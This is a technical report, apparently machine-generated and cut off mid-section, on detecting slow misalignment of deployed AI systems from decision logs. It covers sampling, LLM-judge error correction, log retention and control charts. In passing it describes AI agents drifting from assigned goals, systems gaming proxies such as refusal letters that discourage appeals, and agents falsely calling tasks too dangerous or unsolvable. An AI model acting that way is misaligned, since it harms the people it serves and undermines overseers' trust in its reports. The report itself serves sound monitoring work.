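# Structural drift in deployed AI systems: detecting gradual misalignment from decision logs

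## What structural drift is, and how a log could prove it

Structural drift is a slow, persistent movement of a deployed AI system's decisions away from what the system is meant to achieve. Each decision can look acceptable on its own, so the drift becomes visible only over many decisions. The obvious place to look for it is the operator's decision log.

A hypothetical insurer lets an AI system decide 5,000 household claims a month. The system reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, then pays or refuses. Every refusal gives a reason that fits the policy wording, such as a missing receipt or a ceiling stain that looks older than the storm. A supervisor who opens any one of these files finds a judgment call that a careful human could have made. Some refusals are still wrong, meaning that a full reinvestigation with a visit to the house would overturn them. In January the system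 wrongly refuses 100 claims, or 2.0 per cent. The number rises by four or five a month and reaches 150, or 3.0 per cent, in December. Over the year, about 300 households are refused money that they would have received at January's rate.

Spot checks would probably miss this. If the supervisor reinvestigates fifty randomly chosen claims each month, she should expect to find one wrong refusal in January and one or two in December. About half the time, December's sample will contain no more wrong refusals than January's.

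### The terms

The deployed system in this example includes the language model that reads the claims, the insurer's instructions to it, the databases it consults, any memory that carries over between cases, the threshold above which a claim goes to a human, and the staff who act on the output. Basir (2025) argues for a boundary at least this wide in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, which proposes building social values into AI systems as engineering constraints. Outputs shape what people decide, those decisions change the data the system receives next, and this loop can turn a small design choice into a persistent shift. Basir would also include the users, but here the claimants stay outside the boundary so that a change in them can be distinguished from a change in the system.

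Drift is movement away from a reference point, such as the outcomes a system was meant to produce. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) ask teams to write down the intended outcomes before they build anything, and to keep checking them in real use. Their framework, *AI Application Operations*, grew out of workshops with companies and public agencies. They also cite a review which found that most monitoring of deployed models covers technical metrics such as response time and accuracy. A log kept for those purposes may not record what happened to the person after the decision, which an operator needs to know to detect drift from the intended outcomes.

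A decision log is the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, with the time, the version and, if known, the outcome. A failure is a logged decision that meets a written definition of failure. For the insurer, it is a refusal that reinvestigation would overturn. The failure rate is the share of decisions in a period that are failures. The baseline is the fixed earlier period or level that the operator compares later rates against, which here is January's 2.0 per cent.

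In writing on AI safety, "misalignment" often refers to goals inside a model. Here it means decisions that depart from what operators and affected people want, whatever the cause. A corrupted database can produce misalignment in this sense, and so can a model that has learned to favour refusals because they close files faster. Operators and affected people may want different things, and an insurer could be content with a few extra refusals. The definition therefore applies clearly only to decisions that both sides would reject if they had the full facts, and refusing a valid claim is one of the clearest examples.

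### One name, several meanings

"Structural drift" has no settled meaning. *Structural Drift* (2010) is a paper on sequential learning. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a framework for monitoring models that revise their own outputs, uses the term for a change in how a model formats and organises its answers. This change is one of four components in the framework's drift index, with a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.38 for changes in meaning.

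Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, have something much larger in mind. Their model treats alignment as a stock τ between 0 and 1 that changes over time as follows:

dτ/dt = (safety effort + inherited alignment) − η · Δm

Here Δm is the gap between what AI agents can carry out and what humans can afford to verify, and η is the speed at which unverified work diverges from what people intended. Structural drift is the paper's name for the subtracted term. Alignment then decays whenever verification falls far enough behind, however good the system was at the start. The equation is an assumption of the model rather than a measured law, but it gives a reason to expect slow decay where nobody checks.

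Neighbouring fields use "structural drift" in two other senses. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, reserve the term for cases where a variable gains or loses a cause, as when a new tax begins to affect demand that previously depended on price alone. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, uses it for the drift that would remain even if the user were perfectly rational.

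This report uses "structural drift" in the sense given in the opening sentence. The closest term in the literature is "alignment drift". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a gradual deviation over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions, but cautions that this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes drift that continues unnoticed in the background and never leads to a specific failure. Yao adds that people may enjoy the system more as it drifts, because it seems to know them better. Satisfaction scores could therefore rise throughout the drift.

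By definition, drift is persistent as well as slow, and it usually grows. If a botched update raises the insurer's wrong refusals for two weeks and a repair brings them back down, that is an incident, not drift.

### Neighbouring kinds of drift

A little notation separates structural drift from the two kinds that statisticians know best. Sort the decisions of a month into kinds of case x. Let P(x) be the share of each kind and e(x) the failure rate within it. The overall failure rate is then

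F = Σ P(x) · e(x)

Data drift changes P(x). A stormy winter brings more roof claims, and if roof claims were always harder to judge, F rises even though the system treats each one as before. Concept drift changes the right answer. If a court rules that insurers must pay for a kind of damage they could previously exclude, refusals that were correct in March are wrong in June, so e(x) rises even though the system hasn't changed. Structural drift also raises e(x), but it does so because the system's answers change while the right answers stay the same.

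Usage of the term "concept drift" varies. Many researchers who work on data streams, including Barboza and colleagues, use it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. They divide it into "virtual" drift, a change in the inputs, and "real" drift, a change in the relation between inputs and answers. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives examples. A weather model that suddenly receives winter data faces virtual drift, provided the same readings still mean the same weather. A diagnostic model faces real drift if the same symptoms come to indicate a different illness. In card fraud, both tend to happen at once, which suggests that the two may be hard to separate in practice.

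Goal drift is studied on a different timescale. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and they measured it within single long runs. They had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, gave each a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, and then sent it news and emails that encouraged it to act against that goal. The main score is how far the share of the budget invested in line with the goal falls below its level in an undisturbed run. If the share is 80 per cent in the undisturbed run and 60 per cent in the other, the score is 0.2. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some extent, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

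In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, which showed practically no drift over 30 steps under the same pressure. But many of them drifted when they took over a run in which an older, weaker model had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. This suggests that an agent that starts each day by reading the previous day's notes could carry a deviation from one session to the next. What began as goal drift in one session would then appear in the decision log as structural drift.

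Structural drift is easiest to distinguish from sudden breakdown. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a change as the point in the stream where it ends minus the point where it begins. An abrupt change has width zero. Wider changes can be gradual, where old and new behaviour coexist and the new takes a growing share, or incremental, where a single behaviour shifts continuously. The insurer would see gradual change if it moved its claims to a new model version in stages, and incremental change if someone tightened the refusal threshold a little every month. The framework concentrates on abrupt and gradual changes and leaves out incremental drift, so its results apply less directly to the slowest kind.

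### The case for adding decisions up

Ideally, developers would establish before release that a system will behave, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects reasons to doubt that anyone can do so in general. Checking a system against a formal specification quickly becomes computationally hard, and current training methods optimise imperfect proxies for what people want. The alternative is to monitor the system in use, examining actions either before or after they take effect.

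In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) explained how an imperfect proxy could cause harm gradually. Trial and error works for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and machine learning makes it far more powerful. Goals that are hard to measure require understanding instead, so they benefit less. As a result, systems get better at lowering reported crime than at preventing crime, and better at raising reported life satisfaction than at helping people live well. For a while, people notice the divergence and correct the proxies, but as the systems grow more complex, this becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. There may never be a single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

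Christiano offers this forecast about whole societies as a story rather than a finding, but the same mechanism could operate at a single insurer. Suppose the insurer tunes its system to maximise the share of files that close without an appeal. A refusal letter that discourages a claimant from appealing then scores as well as a correct decision, and each letter can look proper on its own. The insurer's logs can also mislead. *What failure looks like* gives the example of law enforcement that reduces complaints partly by suppressing them. Similarly, if the insurer counted appeals as failures, its recorded failure rate could fall while wrong refusals rose.

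Christiano's other argument concerns which decisions deserve attention. In *low stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters, with "long" meaning much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Formally, the system makes T decisions in sequence. Let ρ bound the difference that any one output can make to expected utility, supposing that the system behaves as wanted ever after. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions that go by before new data can change the system. The low-stakes goal is to fall short of an aligned system's total utility by no more than the order of

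ρ · k · √T

The limit on total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions permit only ten times the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. The theorem holds for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for neural networks but does not prove it. The argument also assumes that the training objective is a good one.

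Household claims are roughly low-stakes for the insurer, though not for a family that has lost its roof. When stakes are low, an average over the log captures nearly everything that matters, and reading single files adds little. The formula also shows why slow detection matters, because k includes the delay between the start of a change and the alarm. If the insurer takes six months to notice and repair a fault, 30,000 claims pass through first. A low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world that can change only in small steps and still deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces". A commenter on the post has since argued that existing techniques are good enough to declare the low-stakes problem solved. Even if that is right, the solution requires collecting data and retraining for as long as the system runs, and someone still has to check whether the retraining keeps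 up.

When a single decision can be catastrophic, a trend in the log appears too late to prevent the harm. In the notation above, ρ is then so large that the bound is of no use. Catalini and colleagues give the example of an automated hedge fund that earns steady returns by accumulating hidden risk and looks excellent on every measure until the day it collapses. The failure rate calculated from that fund's log would be zero until then. Such decisions need to be checked before they take effect, but even that carries no general guarantee. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always determine at run time whether an action will cause harm.

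### The inference and its six premises

The insurer's analyst needs six premises to infer from a worsening in the log that the system is drifting out of alignment.

1. The logged cases represent the system's decisions. If claimants who give up halfway leave no record, or if the log keeps only the cases that staff found odd, the failure rate describes some other population.

2. The judge labels failures correctly and in the same way throughout. The judge is the person or language model that marks each logged decision as a failure or not. A judge who becomes stricter in July creates a rise in July.

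3. The rise exceeds what chance and repeated checking produce. Monthly rates wobble, and an analyst who checks often enough, on enough metrics, will eventually see a worrying one.

4. The cases compared are of the same kind. The case mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of users and requests, has to stay the same, or the analyst has to allow for its changes. Some changes leave no trace in the log. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients: if the severity of illness shifts, recovery among treated patients shifts too, although the treatment works exactly as before.

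5. The cause lies in the system, and not in the world around it. Automatic alarms do not settle this. According to *What Changed?* (2026), common detectors that watch a stream of errors attribute every alarm to a changed relation between inputs and right answers, even when only the inputs have changed.

6. The metric tracks what people care about. The insurer that counts appeals fails here, however careful its statistics.

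Premises 1 to 3 establish that the failure rate among the system's decisions really rose. Adding premises 4 and 5 establishes that something in the system changed, and premise 6 makes that change a departure from what people want. Moderate doubts about the premises add up quickly. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 53 per cent sure that all six hold. If one is false, the system may still be drifting, but the log no longer proves it. Most of the premises, if false, can also hide drift. The failure rate can stay flat while the system gets worse if the judge grows lenient or there is a run of easy cases, so a reassuring log needs nearly as much scrutiny as an alarming one.

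### Three hard cases

Suppose the insurer's model has stayed the same all year, but the company has started selling policies to tenants in older buildings, whose claims were always harder to judge. More people now receive wrong refusals, and the insurer ought to act on that. But the system has not drifted, because each kind of claim fares as it did in January and premise 4 fails for the overall rate. A system can still drift while its model stays the same. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that work together over long periods and whose behaviour shifts without retraining, as accumulated context and shared memory feed back into later outputs. Memory is inside the boundary drawn earlier, so if the insurer's system keeps notes on past claims and those notes slowly make it more likely to refuse claims, that is structural drift even though the model's parameters are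 frozen.

A system's overall failure rate can rise even as the model improves, if its use spreads to riskier decisions. For example, in January a system handles only contents claims and wrongly refuses 2.0 per cent of them. By December it wrongly refuses 1.5 per cent of contents claims, but these are now only 60 per cent of its work. The rest is water damage, where it wrongly refuses 5 per cent, so the overall rate has risen to 2.9 per cent. The system has improved on contents claims, but water damage has no January baseline for comparison. If a contents claim averages £800 and a water claim £8,000, wrong refusals cost claimants about £1,600 per hundred claims in January and £16,720 in December. The failure rate doesn't reflect the size of that increase, because a lost phone and a ruined kitchen each count as one failure.

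Whether to call this structural drift depends on how the spread came about. If the insurer's managers decided to extend the system to water damage, the useful question is whether human handlers would have done better on those claims. If the system's use spread through a dozen small adjustments to thresholds and routing that nobody weighed as a whole, the label fits much better, since the thresholds and the staff are parts of the deployed system. The definition is unclear about cases between these two, and the failure rate alone is not enough to settle them.

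A system can be misaligned from its first day without drifting. For example, it might wrongly refuse 6 per cent of claims in both January and December, when experienced handlers would have wrongly refused 2 per cent. Its decisions are far from what people want, but any method that compares later months with a baseline from the system's own past will miss this. Detecting the problem requires a standard from outside the log, such as the handlers' error rate or a target that the insurer set before launch. These methods also miss drift that happened before logging began, because a baseline taken after six months of slow decline treats the worsened performance as normal.

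## Turning a decision log into a failure rate

The hypothetical insurer's wrong refusals rose from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent of claims, but no real log has a column that marks a refusal as wrong. Someone has to choose which decisions to examine, and then a judge has to decide which of them failed. Premise 1 is about how the decisions are chosen, and premise 2 is about the judge. Both depend on what the operator recorded at the time, because nobody can reconstruct January's prompt or model version in December.

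### What each record needs

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a record for medicine. It is called MedLog and is modelled on syslog, the standard that computer systems use to record events. Each call to a model creates one record with nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model instance, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, the outputs, the outcomes, and user feedback. The table below matches these fields to what someone looking for drift would need.

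| What to record | MedLog field | What an analyst cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision and of each input | Header | Put decisions in order, or tell fresh data from stale |
| Input | Inputs | Compare similar cases, or relabel old ones |
| Output, with any stated reason | Outputs | Label the decision at all |
| Model version | Model instance | Match a rise to an update |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Inputs | Tell a changed instruction from a changed model |
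| Tools and retrieved material | Internal artifacts | Trace a bad decision to a failed lookup or a wrong database entry |
| Human action | Outcomes or user feedback | Know whether staff followed, changed or ignored the output |
| Later outcome | Outcomes | Check the label against what happened |

A MedLog record begins with a message sent when the call starts, and later messages with the same identifier add the output, the outcome and any feedback. A call that crashes therefore still leaves a record, and an outcome that arrives months later can still be linked to its decision. The first message also keeps abandoned claims in the log, which premise 1 requires.

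Noori and colleagues ran MedLog in four clinical deployments. At the University Hospital of Bern, it recorded 223,840 calls to a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. The model seriously underestimated risk when a patient's laboratory results were old. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Clinicians might think a patient with the lower score was safer, when the score only reflected outdated data. An earlier offline evaluation had found a minor effect, but it had excluded times when key measurements were missing. The Bern analysts could see the problem because their records included both the age of the inputs and the later outcome.

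MedLog's internal artifacts field is optional, which suits drift analysis badly because, in a system built on a language model, changes in memory or retrieved documents would show in that field. An insurer that adopted the schema should fill it in for at least a random share of its claims.

Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a production system that had a similar gap. It had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, the services that supplied extra data slowed down, and the system fell back on a simpler model with partial inputs. Response times stayed within target and few calls failed, but the decisions became more generic and were sometimes wrong. Quality figures, such as how often people accepted or overrode a decision, were kept in a separate monitoring system, and the fault was found only when someone matched spikes in response time against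 them. Pandey doesn't name the system or give the size of the drop, so the case is evidence that such a failure can go unnoticed, but not of how much damage it does. A log field recording which path each decision took would have allowed a direct comparison between the normal and fallback paths.

Scattered logs appear to be a common complaint. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring. When many agents run at once, communication delays make it impossible to capture all their states at the same instant. The report also lists drift detection as a barrier, along with obtaining the agreed baseline and correct labels that drift detection needs. In live use, those labels often arrive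 late, cost a lot or never come. Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views, so their report is a better guide to what goes wrong than to how often.

### Choosing which decisions to examine

The insurer cannot reinvestigate 5,000 claims a month, so it has to sample them. In a random sample, every decision is equally likely to be selected, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share in the whole log.

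A stratified sample divides the log into groups and draws from each at its own rate. The analyst then weights each group by its size:

F = Σ (N_h / N) · f_h

Here N_h is the number of decisions in group h, N is the total number of decisions, and f_h is the failure rate in the sample from group h. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 of its 5,000 monthly claims. A paid claim cannot be a wrong refusal, so the failure rate among paid claims is zero and nobody needs to check them. In January, 300 claims drawn from the whole log would contain about six wrong refusals, while 300 drawn from the refusals alone would contain about thirty. Thirty out of 300 is 10 per cent, and multiplying by the refusals' one-fifth share of all claims gives an overall failure rate of 2.0 per cent. The margin of error is less than half as wide as with the simple random sample. At 300 a month, the insurer would reinvestigate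 3,600 claims a year, or 6 per cent of its 60,000.

 

The weights are easy to forget. Without them, the same sample would give an estimated failure rate of 10 per cent, and if the mix of the sample changed from month to month, the unweighted rate would change even though the system had not changed.

Complaints cannot give a failure rate, because the chance that a failure leads to a complaint is unknown and can change. If 30 per cent of the 100 households wrongly refused in January complain, the insurer receives 30 justified complaints. If only 20 per cent of the 150 wrongly refused in December complain, it again receives 30, so the complaint count doesn't show the rise. Surveys have a similar weakness. A workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Complaints are still valuable for finding kinds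 of failure that nobody had thought to define, and a random sample can then measure how often those failures occur.

The same caution applies to risk-triggered logging, which MedLog allows in order to save storage. If the system keeps full traces only for cases a rule marks as risky, a change to the rule changes the population under study.

### From log entries to labels

The next task is to label the sampled records. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. The paper, which has contributors from the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, is mainly for researchers who test AI agents, but an insurer could adapt the procedure as follows.

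1. Define the purpose. The insurer wants to know whether wrong refusals became more common during the year. The analyst also needs the context of each decision, including the instructions, tools and thresholds in force at the time.

2. Prepare the database. This means standardising formats and removing sensitive information. The guide also suggests filtering out incomplete runs, which suits a benchmark but could delete evidence of drift. The insurer should count abandoned claims before setting them aside.

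3. Explore the logs by reading them. Dubois and colleagues were puzzled by low scores in a hacking test until they read some transcripts and found agents declining steps as "too dangerous".

4. Refine the question until it names something observable. "Was the refusal unfair?" might become "Does the letter cite a missing receipt that is in the file?"

5. Develop a scanner, the guide's word for any automated method of finding a pattern, including a judge. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways. Language models make different mistakes: some continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some report content that isn't there. Requiring the model to cite the relevant passage reduces the second problem.

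6. Validate the scanner against human labels, ideally from people who cannot see its answers. They need to review cases that it passed as well as cases that it flagged, or its missed failures will never come to light.

7. Use the results. The guide recommends comparing them with a baseline and reporting rates for the whole population instead of striking examples.

In the guide's example, the scanner chose the right one of four labels for 99.0 per cent of the validation cases. That is good accuracy for measuring frequent behaviour, but a 1 per cent labelling error is half the size of a 2 per cent failure rate.

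Dubois and colleagues also widened their definition of an indirect refusal after validation showed that some agents abandoned tasks they claimed were unsolvable. Such a change improves a single study but can distort a comparison over time. If the insurer widens its definition of failure in July, it has to relabel January's claims under the new definition before comparing the two months.

A judge can also make useful observations that are never counted in the failure rate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering agent for food and drink brands, using generated conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or order confirmation,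 but the scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored all these scores because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks.

An earlier set of 381 conversations from the same company is relevant to step 2. Of these, 121 failed the gate, all because the agent had returned no reply. An analyst who filtered out incomplete runs would have removed all of these failures.

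### The judge's errors in numbers

Two figures describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it labels as failures, and specificity is the share of good decisions that it labels as good. If p is the true failure rate, the observed rate q is

q = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

The first term counts failures that the judge catches, and the second counts good decisions that it wrongly flags. With 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, the results look like this:

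| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% | 2.88% |
| 2% | 90% | 98% | 3.76% |
| 1% | 90% | 97% | 3.87% |

When failures are rare, most of the judge's flags are false alarms, so a real doubling of the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent raises the observed rate by less than a third. More worryingly, if specificity falls by one percentage point while the system stays the same, the observed rate rises by more than it would in a real doubling (last row).

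The insurer's own drift would also look smaller than it is. With the first judge, its rise from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent would appear as a rise from 3.76 to 4.64 per cent, so an increase of a half would look like one of less than a quarter.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

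An observed rate of 2.88 per cent then becomes (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1 per cent, which is the true rate. In practice the operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled cases, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The ordering agent's gate is the extreme case. Its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is one, so the formula divides zero by zero, and no calculation can recover the true rate from the gate's results.

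Small calibration sets cause problems long before that point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of review items were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity was 87.1 per cent and its specificity 96.8 per cent. With that specificity, any observed rate below 3.2 per cent produces a negative estimate, which the study sets to zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a true error rate of about 1 to 9 per cent, which is a tolerable range for common events and far too wide for the insurer's 2 per cent. Estimating a specificity of 98 per cent to within half a point takes about 3,000 randomly chosen good decisions with human labels. The insurer could manage with fewer by concentrating on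 refusals, but the work would still be considerable.

The other weakness is that the formula assumes the judge's error rates stay constant. Suppose an operator measures the judge's specificity at 98 per cent in January, and by June it has slipped to 97 per cent. With January's specificity, the formula corrects June's observed failure rate of 3.87 per cent to 2.1 per cent, although the true rate is still 1 per cent. The operator would falsely report that the failure rate had doubled, and the correction would make that report look more trustworthy.

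### Keeping the judge still

The simplest remedy is to freeze the judge's model, instructions and settings. An operator can do this if it runs the model on its own machines, but if it rents the model through a provider, it depends on the provider to keep serving the same model under the same name.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which that may have gone wrong. An agent chose among eleven prompting strategies and gradually shifted towards those an evaluator, GPT-4o, preferred. Liu measured how strongly habits learned on text tasks carried over to image tasks, treating a score above 0.5 as substantial. In May 2026 the score averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and the same dated model name, it was exactly zero in all eight.

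The evidence is too weak to support Liu's claim that a silent update to the model is the only plausible explanation. Both batches went through a third-party proxy, and when Liu repeated the test on 27 June through a different service, the strong effect returned. A technical fault, such as unreadable replies from the evaluator, could also explain exact zeros in eight runs that involve random choices. An operator faces the same problem in either case, because the May and June results were not comparable and nothing in the model's name indicated this.

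If the judge has to change, the new judge can relabel old logs. Suppose the insurer's true failure rate stays at 2 per cent, but its new judge has a specificity of 97 per cent instead of 98. The observed rate rises from 3.76 to 4.74 per cent. Relabelling January's claims with the new judge also gives 4.74 per cent, so the apparent drift disappears. Dubois and colleagues add that a new model requires validating the whole scanner again, because models can respond differently to the same instructions.

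Relabelling helps only if the operator knows that the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to detect such a change. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of items, which Li calls anchors. The current judge scores anchors at regular intervals among the new cases, and a statistical test tracks the gap between its scores and the human labels. The anchors never change, so only a change in the judge, and not one in the system, can affect that gap.

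A change in the judge may trigger the system alarm before enough anchors have accumulated to show that the judge is the cause. Li's method therefore waits for a set number of further cases before attributing the alarm to the system. In tests on two public datasets, it detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs on the first dataset. It also identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs in which stricter instructions to the judge had distorted the main measure.

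These results are promising, but they come from a single-author preprint. When both alarms sound within the waiting period, the method always attributes them to the judge, so it initially fails to report real drift that coincides with a judge update. Anchors can also become outdated. If the insurer's anchors all come from contents claims, they may not reveal that a judge has become stricter only about water damage.

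The most dependable remedy is a new human-labelled sample in every period. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator that combines such a sample with the judge's labels:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ · (judge's rate in whole period − judge's rate in sample)

The factor λ sets the judge's weight in the estimate. Suppose the insurer draws 1,000 claims at random, of which about 200 are refusals that someone has to reinvestigate. People find 24 wrong refusals, or 2.4 per cent of the sample. The judge flags 4.2 per cent of the sample but only 3.8 per cent of the whole month's claims, which suggests that the failure rate is slightly higher in the sample than in the month. For a judge with the original error rates, the best λ is about 0.48, and the estimate becomes 2.2 per cent. Using the judge narrows the margin of error from about 0.9 to 0.7 percentage points.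 The comparison uses only that month's labels, so it does not depend on the judge behaving as it did in January.

Two hundred reinvestigations a month are expensive, and the human reviewers' standards can drift too. The insurer could test for that drift by mixing some of January's files, with the dates hidden, into December's batch.

### How long to keep the log

Relabelling and human rechecks both require old records, so the slowest drift an operator can detect depends on how long it keeps its logs. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless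 other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor its operation. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They would probably not apply to the hypothetical insurer in any case, since the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

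Six months is too short for the drift in the example. At the end of December, an insurer that had kept only the minimum would hold records from July onwards, when the failure rate had already reached about 2.5 per cent. It would see half of the year's rise and have no January baseline. If the same rise took three years, any six-month window would contain less than 0.2 percentage points of it. Article 72's duty to follow performance over a system's lifetime therefore seems to call for keeping at least some records for longer than six months.

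The Act's general logging rule also does not list later outcomes among the things to record. Canada's directive on automated decisions in government explicitly requires departments to develop processes to monitor outcomes on a scheduled basis, as quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023).

Keeping everything forever would harm the people whose claims are in the log. Their files contain addresses, financial details and photographs of their homes, and EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. Removing names may not be enough, because times and details of activity can still identify someone, as Rao and colleagues note. MedLog offers ways to reduce the exposure, such as restricting access by role, storing references instead of raw content, and keeping summaries for longer than detailed traces. But a new judge cannot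 relabel a decision from a summary, or from a reference to a file that no longer exists.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep all records for a year, and a random sample of 300 refusals a month for as long as the system runs, with direct identifiers removed and the human labels attached. The long-term archive would grow by 3,600 files a year, out of 60,000 claims, and would preserve a baseline that any later judge could relabel. However, it may contain too little information to study small groups. Shen and colleagues ask what an operator should log so that it can later investigate unfair treatment of a group that nobody identified in advance. A group that receives 1 per cent of refusals would have about 36 files a year in the archive, and the insurer might be unable to find even those if it had removed ages and postcodes to protect privacy.

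## Detecting a failure rate that worsens slowly

Labeling a random sample of decisions every week gives an operator a series of failure counts. Testing Premise 3 means checking whether a rise in that series is larger than chance would produce. This is hard when drift is slow because no week differs much from the one before. The evidence has to come from many weeks in which the count is slightly higher than expected.

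Suppose a bank's AI assistant answers 40,000 customer messages a week, and staff check a random 1,000 of them. The baseline failure rate is 2 per cent, so they expect to find 20 failures a week. Assume that their labels are correct and that one failure does not make another more likely. The table gives sixteen weeks of invented counts and three running figures explained below.

| Week | Failures | CUSUM | Weighted average | Mean of previous four weeks |
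|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 19.8 | – |
| 2 | 22 | 0 | 20.2 | – |
| 3 | 18 | 0 | 19.8 | – |
| 4 | 23 | 0 | 20.4 | – |
| 5 | 21 | 0 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| 7 | 22 | 0 | 21.4 | 21.5 |
| 8 | 26 | 2 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 24 | 2 | 22.6 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 27 | 5 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| 11 | 25 | 6 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| 12 | 29 | 11 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| 13 | 27 | 14 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| 14 | 30 | 20 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
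| 15 | 28 | 24 | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| 16 | 31 | 31 | 27.5 | 28.5 |

By the end, about 3 per cent of the 40,000 weekly messages fail, roughly 400 more than at the baseline.

### Judging each week on its own

The oldest method is the control chart, a plot of a rate or count over time with limits that chance alone rarely crosses. Shewhart (1931) developed it for factories at Bell Telephone Laboratories. For a weekly sample of n decisions and a baseline failure rate p₀, the upper limit is

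n · p₀ + 3 · √(n · p₀ · (1 − p₀))

The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, which measures the typical size of chance swings. Sigma is 4.43 failures here, so the limit is 20 + 3 × 4.43 = 33.3. The worst week has 31 failures, so the chart never raises an alarm. If the failure rate stayed at 2 per cent, a week would exceed the limit by chance about once in eight years.

Shewhart's chart is good at detecting sudden breakdowns. If a botched update doubled the failure rate to 4 per cent overnight, the next weekly count would have about an 85 per cent chance of crossing the limit. The chart is slow to detect drift because it compares each week's count with the limit separately, so a count of 31 gives the same result whether it follows fifteen ordinary weeks or a steady climb.

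The invented counts are also smoother than real ones would be. If the true rate rose along the same line, random variation would push at least one week over the limit in about three runs out of four, mostly towards the end. So the chart can detect this drift, but usually late.

### Adding up the excesses

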